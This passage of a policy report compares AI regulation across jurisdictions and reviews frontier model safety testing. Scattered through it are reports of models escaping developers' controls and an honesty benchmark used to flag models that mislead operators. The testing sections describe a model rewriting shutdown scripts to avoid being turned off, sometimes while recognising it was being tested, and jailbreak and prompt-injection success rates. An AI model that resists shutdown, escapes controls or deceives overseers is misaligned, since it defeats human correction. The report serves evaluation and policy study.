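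Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased models. They must then follow it, which gives them a reason to promise little. Unlike China's rules, the law also covers models that the public cannot use. The framework must address internal use, and developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

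Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But late amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's parameters only if it results in death or injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a similar escape would probably be reportable only under a clause on deception. That clause applies if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

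The whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general labour law. The legislature removed contractors from the protections before the final vote. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. At the rate reported for the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations.

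### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. While it was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) considered it similar to the final version of California's SB 53 and noted that she could ask for amendments. She signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it even closer to SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
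|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Essentially the same |
| Safety framework | Large developers write, publish and follow one | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
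| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | General state labour law only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also assigns oversight to a new office within its financial regulator. This may matter more than the larger fines because the regulator has experience supervising banks.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while those that matched what companies were already doing became law. Illinois has since gone a little further with SB 315, which requires annual independent safety audits. California dropped that requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition.

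The Assembly committee listed AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. Content laws have brought together people with no particular interest in frontier models, including parents, performers and victims of image abuse.

### Deepfakes, companions and "woke" models

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act punishes people who publish fakes and platforms that leave them up but, unlike the EU's new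 ban, does not cover the companies whose image generators made them.

States have added their own rules. California alone passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). ZwillGen (2025) found that some states were considering frontier bills while others concentrated on uses such as companion chatbots. New York's companion law came first, in November 2025, and requires a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

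California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a plan for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. China's rule is stricter, since it forbids virtual partners for minors.

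Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and similar conduct. This capability test for a content harm would have been hard to pass, since almost any general chatbot can be prompted to say something terrible. Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors using the technology.

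The federal government has also set content rules for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Companies can still sell any model to other customers, so this is far from the Chinese system. But the order does express a government preference about political output, and vendors may find it easier to adjust one model for all their customers than to maintain a separate federal version. The order does not address dangerous capabilities.

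### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops the government from restricting speech because of its content, unless the restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts allow narrow exceptions for speech such as obscenity, fraud and defamation. An American court would strike down China's list of 31 risks, which includes a ban on undermining national unity.

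Narrower rules can fail too. In 2024 California banned the distribution of deceptive deepfakes about candidates in the months around an election. The law was challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025, because it restricted too much political speech when the state had less restrictive options. The Take It Down Act is easier to defend in court because it concerns intimate images and consent, not political opinions. Its critics worry more about the 48-hour removal deadline, because a platform that cannot check a complaint in time has a strong reason to delete the picture even if it is lawful.

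Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's answers were protected. If other courts agreed, states would have much more freedom to regulate companion chatbots.

Rules about capabilities raise fewer of these problems. A duty to test a model for hacking skills, or to secure its parameters, applies regardless of the opinions the model expresses. Governments have long regulated dangerous activities that also involve speech, and courts judge such rules less strictly.

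SB 53 could be challenged, however, because it works mainly by making companies publish information, and the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. Describing a procedure for testing models is more factual than defining hate speech, so SB 53 looks easier to defend. A company could still argue that statements about catastrophic AI risk are themselves controversial opinions. A ban on publishing open-weight models would probably be harder to defend, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

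### Attempts to override the states

After Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required the largest developers to report their safety tests to the government, Washington put more effort into stopping state rules than into replacing the order. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) gives a Democratic congresswoman's account of the attempts to block state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on such laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to add the ban to a defence bill. When that also failed, it ordered the Justice Department to take action against states that had passed AI laws.

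The ten-year ban threatened state laws on content as well as those on frontier AI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed it, was worried about children's safety online and her state's protection of musicians' voices. People concerned about content therefore helped preserve the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk.

Later proposals have mostly left state child-protection laws in place. In the December 2025 order that set up the Justice Department's campaign, Trump told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing models but not laws on using them. Most content rules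 would therefore have survived, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws.

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

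### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI safety bill in Congress grew out of that draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the duties the bill would place on developers, which increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. One sponsor says coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research, so the bill partly resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Another sponsor cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's tests that same week.

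In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) describes how the draft would let the government block models, but only in rare cases. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same thresholds for death or damage as California's law, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

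The word "imminent" is a serious obstacle. A model that can design a pathogen may be dangerous from the day it is released, but the government can hardly show in advance that an unknown customer is about to use it for that purpose.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. But Hashim finds some parts of the bill better than the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

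Amodei's June essay offers a partial defence of the draft, since he asked there for a power to block releases with protections against political favouritism. Court review is one such protection, and Hashim notes that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. But a court could check the government even if Congress set a lower threshold. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He also called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

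Both bills would override state rules such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but would leave child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption say a company cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. Obernolte and his co-sponsors want a single standard for this reason. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. The Trump administration has also argued that regulation would surrender the American lead to China. Some supporters also say they want to protect startups.

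The worry about a patchwork is reasonable but so far exaggerated for frontier models, since New York largely copied California. Illinois's audits and any stronger future state laws would make the problem more serious. The point about startups is weak here because the full duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Trahan replies to the argument about China that California still has many of the world's top AI companies. This is true, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires little of them, so their presence there is almost no evidence of what a demanding law would do.

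A stronger argument against preemption is that states acted while Congress did not, and a weak federal law would prevent them from making up for its weaknesses. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Trahan's position is awkward because she credits the defeat of the ten-year ban with saving SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but her own bill would also displace them, replacing them with federal duties.

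### After the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. There is still no federal frontier law, but the proposals have become more ambitious. Trahan now wants to put evaluators inside the largest laboratories and make developers report near misses, which could include an escape that hurt nobody. Her updated FRONTIER Act would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk.

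The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, would pass within months. He thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate.

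However, Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both houses, which by Hashim's count would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat might make Trump more willing to sign. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress towards a lighter law, and welcomes this.

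The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her updated version as a new bill.

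## Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

Britain convened the first summit on frontier risk, but its Parliament, like the US Congress, has passed laws on harmful content and none on frontier models. South Korea covers both subjects in a single act. Japan relies mostly on guidance, and India has binding rules on synthetic media but only guidelines on dangerous capabilities.

### Britain's content law and the chatbots it missed

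The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social networks, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act was written for services on which people share content with each other, and a chatbot often isn't one. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornography. A companion app that talks to one user at a time may therefore be exempt. But Katten, a law firm, points out that AI-generated content counts as user-generated content once someone shares it on a social network, so whether the law covers a picture can depend on where it appears. According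 to Lewis Silkin, Ofcom could investigate one chatbot over sexualised images only because its owner had built it into a social platform.

Parliament has begun to close this gap with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that companies must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and block re-uploads. The Act is also a step towards applying the rules on illegal content to AI chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply with an Ofcom decision on intimate images. According to the law firm Wiggin, making or supplying a "nudification" tool is now a crime. The American Take It Down Act sets the same deadline for removing images but does not ban these tools.

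### What the AI Safety Institute dropped and kept

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the main responsibility for frontier risk in Britain. It has more than 100 technical specialists and tests advanced models, often before release, but it cannot license a model, fine a developer or block a launch.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, 2025), he wrote that the institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*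 also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

Kyle played down the change in a statement to Parliament, saying that the name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that "a whole range of harms to people and society" would go unaddressed. His concern had some basis, because the government's original plan in 2023 listed societal impacts as one of four subjects for the institute's tests, alongside loss of control, dual-use capabilities and the security of AI systems.

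The institute still dealt with content as well as capabilities after it was renamed. It dropped bias but kept child sexual abuse material. The subjects on Kyle's list concern crime and national security. Loss of control was not among his examples, but it remained part of the institute's work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the institute's role includes working with developers to strengthen security and alignment before release.

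### The frontier bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced such a bill.

*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps this leaves. The state has no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop its deployment, and developers are not required to report incidents. A company does not have to act if AISI thinks its model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee recommends several kinds of law, including one that would require developers to prevent harm.

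Its complaint about access looks justified. In October Narayan reported, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but those weeks of work would have been unnecessary if a regulator had a legal right to see the models.

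Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a British frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release on 6 December. He argued that Britain might lose access to the best models if it acted alone. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

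*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith, who opposes new powers, attributes this to regulatory friction. But the British delays occurred without a frontier law, and the EU's higher figure cannot be due entirely to its frontier duties, because the EU also has strict privacy and competition rules. Delays to public releases are weak evidence about AISI's private access, the part of Reynolds' argument that is hardest to check from outside.

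Meanwhile, in October the government also sought powers over AI developers by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Smith thinks a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its models or make it run tests, and punish it for refusing. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since the power would depend on where people use a model. It probably wouldn't cover a model that its developer uses only in-house.

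The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explicitly links the bill to loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The bill was not yet law at the end of November, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that it was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December.

Reynolds' remarks are hard to reconcile with Narayan's promise in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had already described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. For now, the government officially plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The prime minister,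 Andy Burnham, wants major safeguards in place before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, as Barker (2026) explains in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* If the government waits for international agreement first, a British frontier AI law could easily be more than a year away.

### South Korea's single act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. It contains three sets of duties, each with a different trigger:

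- **Labelling.** Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI, and must mark its output. Realistic fake sound, pictures and video need a notice that people can clearly recognise.
- **High-impact uses.** In fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy, companies must manage risks, keep a human in charge, and be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible.
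- **Safety of the largest models.** Developers above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the ministry the results.

The safety duties resemble the EU's in outline but are less specific and carry much weaker penalties. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which names CBRN weapons and loss of control, the Act names no particular dangers. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

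When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world yet met the conditions for the safety duties. That may have changed, because Anthropic's largest models pass the compute test if Nesov's guess about them is right, though they may not meet the decree's other conditions. For most of the year, the safety duties may have applied to nobody, while the labelling duties applied to any company offering generative AI to Koreans.

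The Act itself requires labels and leaves most content bans to other Korean laws. Since 2024, people who knowingly possess or watch sexual deepfakes have risked up to three years in prison. Election law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, much like the California law that a federal judge struck down.

### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025, companies are to "endeavour" to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The Act has no fines and no list of forbidden outputs or models. It set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister, to coordinate policy.

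In Japan, content harms mostly fall under older laws that do not mention AI. For example, a sexual deepfake of an adult may count as defamation or obscenity. Since April 2025, the largest platforms have also had to respond promptly to requests to take down material that violates someone's rights. One gap is that the child pornography law protects real children, so it may not cover a picture of a child who does not exist.

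Frontier risk falls almost entirely under voluntary arrangements. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which in 2023 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should check their models for CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to copy themselves. Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which publishes testing guides but cannot make anyone use them.

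Guidance can work well on companies that deal with the same ministries year after year and do not want to embarrass them. It is less likely to influence a developer in California or Hangzhou with little business in Japan. Japan can adapt its guidance quickly when the dangers change, because it does not have to amend a statute. But if a company refused to let anyone examine a dangerous model, officials could do little under the AI Promotion Act except say so publicly.

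### India's guidelines and its rules on synthetic media

India's IT ministry published non-binding AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They advise against a separate AI law for now and instead recommend existing laws, voluntary measures and a national database of AI incidents. They list loss of control among the risks. They also mention "systemic risks", but use the term in another sense, giving market concentration and geopolitical disruption of the AI supply chain as examples.

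India's binding rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026 as amendments to its rules for online platforms. They cover realistic artificial sound, pictures and video. Services that let people create such material must label it and embed information about its origin. They must also try to prevent illegal uses, including sexual images made without consent and forged documents. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

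Platforms must remove illegal material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36, and certain intimate images within two hours of a complaint. Critics of the American 48-hour deadline say it encourages platforms to delete lawful material, and that criticism applies more strongly to these shorter deadlines. The definition of synthetic media covers sound and images, so it would not include a chatbot's written instructions for making a pathogen.

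India has practical reasons to put content safety before systemic risk. Deepfakes hurt people in India whichever country the model came from, and the platforms that spread them have Indian users, offices and staff. India already had rules for those platforms, so the ministry could amend the rules instead of building a new institution. Capability tests require scarce specialists, and tests of unreleased models also require the cooperation of developers, nearly all of whom are abroad. Strict duties on frontier developers might also burden India's few young model companies before they had built anything dangerous.

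These reasons make the choice understandable but not inevitable. The EU also has few frontier developers, but it regulates foreign ones by making compliance a condition of access to its market. India has a huge market too, and South Korea adopted frontier duties with a much smaller one.

### The seven jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Binding content rules | Binding frontier rules | Main responsible body |
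|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing and content tests, labels, limits on AI companions | None | CAC |
| European Union | Labels, bans on some sexual image generation, Digital Services Act | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | European Commission, including its AI Office |
| United States | Take It Down Act; state laws on companions and deepfakes | State laws only, including California's SB 53 | Federal Trade Commission for image removal; state authorities |
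| Britain | Online Safety Act, Crime and Policing Act | None | Ofcom for content; AISI tests models but has no powers |
| South Korea | Labels under the AI Basic Act; laws on sexual and election deepfakes | AI Basic Act safety duties, with small fines | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | General criminal and platform laws | None | AI Strategic Headquarters, through guidance |
| India | Labels and rapid removal of illegal material | None | Ministry of Electronics and IT |

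All seven jurisdictions in the table have binding content rules. Of the six democratic jurisdictions, three have no binding frontier rules, and the United States has them only in some states. This does not support the claim, sometimes made, that democracies regulate capability while authoritarian states regulate content. China fits the claim, but it is the only authoritarian state in the table.

The political system seems to matter more for which content a state restricts. Only China makes companies test a chatbot's political answers before launch. The other governments mostly target sexual images, fraud, election fakes and harm to children. The distinction is not absolute, because Indian officials can order platforms to remove material that threatens the country's sovereignty or public order, and the US government refuses to buy models it considers ideologically biased.

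Whether a country has frontier developers does not explain the pattern either. The United States and China have most of them, and neither has a national law on frontier AI. Britain, Japan and India have not passed strict rules, though such rules may be easier to pass when they apply to other countries' companies.

The table also shows only written rules. South Korea has an entry under frontier rules, although its duties may not have applied to any model when they took effect. Britain has no entry there, but its specialists examine some of the world's most capable models before their public release.

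## What tests of models show about the two kinds of safety

The British specialists who examine models before release mainly test what the models can do, while a Chinese company preparing to file a chatbot with regulators tests what the chatbot says. If good results on one kind of test predicted good results on the other, a government would need only one kind.

Some of the most direct evidence that the two kinds of safety do not go together comes from CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry. In early 2026 it tested AI agents that run on people's own devices. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published such results without naming the products, so outsiders cannot check which agents failed.

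### How testers build and score each kind of test

A content test, such as the one in China's filing procedure, measures the share of a model's answers that contain nothing from a list of forbidden outputs. Refusing a request for forbidden content counts as a success.

To evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, testers start with a kind of damage, such as a cyberattack, and identify the skills needed to cause it. They set tasks that require those skills, give the model tools and try to get its best performance. In these tests, a refusal makes the result unreliable because testers can't see what the model can do.

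A raw score means little without a comparison. Testers can compare a model with an older one whose risks they already understand, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a relative assessment. They can also compare it with people, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does by converting its cybersecurity results into years of human experience. Models managed tasks for someone with less than a year of experience in 2023, and tasks that typically need more than ten years in 2025.

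Two further kinds of test matter for systemic risk. One measures how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, and the other how an agent behaves when it has a chance to misbehave.

| Test | What testers do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Ask questions likely to provoke forbidden answers | Few forbidden answers |
| Dangerous capability | Set hard tasks and try to prevent refusals | The model fails the tasks |
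| Safeguards | Try to get round the model's refusals and filters | Attacks rarely succeed |
| Behaviour | Give an agent a job that it could do dishonestly | It does the job as asked |

Safeguard tests are the closest to content tests, since both look at outputs. The main difference is that safeguard testers try hard to get past the model's protections.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it calls the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. At its launch in late 2025 the platform tracked cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI explains its first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

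Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area, and a risk index combines the two. Capability scores come from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on subjects such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work. Safety scores come from benchmarks that measure honesty, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

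A simplified index shows what combining them does:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety. Its risk is 80 × 10 ÷ 100, or 8. Model B scores only 50 for capability but 60 for safety, so its risk is 50 × 40 ÷ 100, or 20. The weaker model comes out two and a half times as risky because it is so much easier to misuse. If model A's developer then published its parameters, and users stripped out safeguards until its safety score fell to 40, its risk would jump from 8 to 48. (The formula and the scores are invented for illustration.)

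In the first report, the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Indexes for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas, while the index for xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

The biology results show why the platform keeps the two scores separate. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but on one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Open-weight and closed models had similar scores overall, although the most capable models were mostly closed.

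In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety from loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse questions about weapons and how to filter its inputs, but these methods do much less to stop a model from misleading its operators. On MASK, an honesty benchmark that Concordia AI uses as an early warning of loss of control, only four models in the 2025 report scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

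In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed what it called a key threshold. Greater capability alone would be unlikely to explain a rise that large. In the simplified formula, raising model A's capability score from 80 to 100 would only raise its risk from 8 to 10. Either safety got much worse, or the models started from a low score, or the index gives special weight to the threshold. Concordia AI had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than four weeks before it announced the increase. Some of the increase may therefore come from a change in the tests or the weights, and a government should not conclude from it that AI became several times more dangerous over the summer.

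### A closer look at DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a much more detailed study of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the study. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings, and that DeepSeek did not review or veto them. These are good terms, but Concordia AI also offers consulting and ranks the models of companies that might hire it, so its interest is partly commercial.

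The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI. They found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in the platform's four areas and in a fifth, harmful manipulation. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. It scored above human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

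The DeepSeek model's lower capability did not make it safe to deploy. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek's official service can include these protections, but anyone who downloads the model's parameters can leave them out. A content test of the official service would therefore measure only the safer of two quite different versions.

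The shutdown result is the least like anything measured in a content test. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising the test as a test. It may have acted out the story the testers seemed to expect, or it may have behaved better than it would outside a test, in which case 40% is too low.

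### Tests run by governments

The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering ability, cost, security and censorship.

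CAISI's most striking results were for DeepSeek's R1-0528. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

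The last result would nearly pass by Beijing's standards, and DeepSeek offers a public chatbot in China, where the rules require filing. So a company can satisfy China's content regulator while its model does badly on security. CAISI had an interest in making American models look good, but its benchmarks cover risks that would also matter to Chinese customers, such as whether an agent can be tricked into stealing passwords.

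The figures are out of date. In June 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the US government to publish security assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release, still wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are" 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. That ratio comes from tests of R1-0528, which came out in May 2025. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro was substantially safer than even its predecessor from April 2026, so the ratio is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current model.

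Some leading Western models also have weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost to make four of them help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be overcome at low cost.

CAICT has been fairly hard on Chinese companies, considering that its parent ministry's job includes promoting them. In November 2025 it reported on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes.

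CAICT observes in the same report that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks. Version 2.0 of its benchmark, from February 2026, has since added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the older tests of content. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a process in which companies register, CAICT runs the tests and then issues certificates. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part.

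### What censorship studies measure

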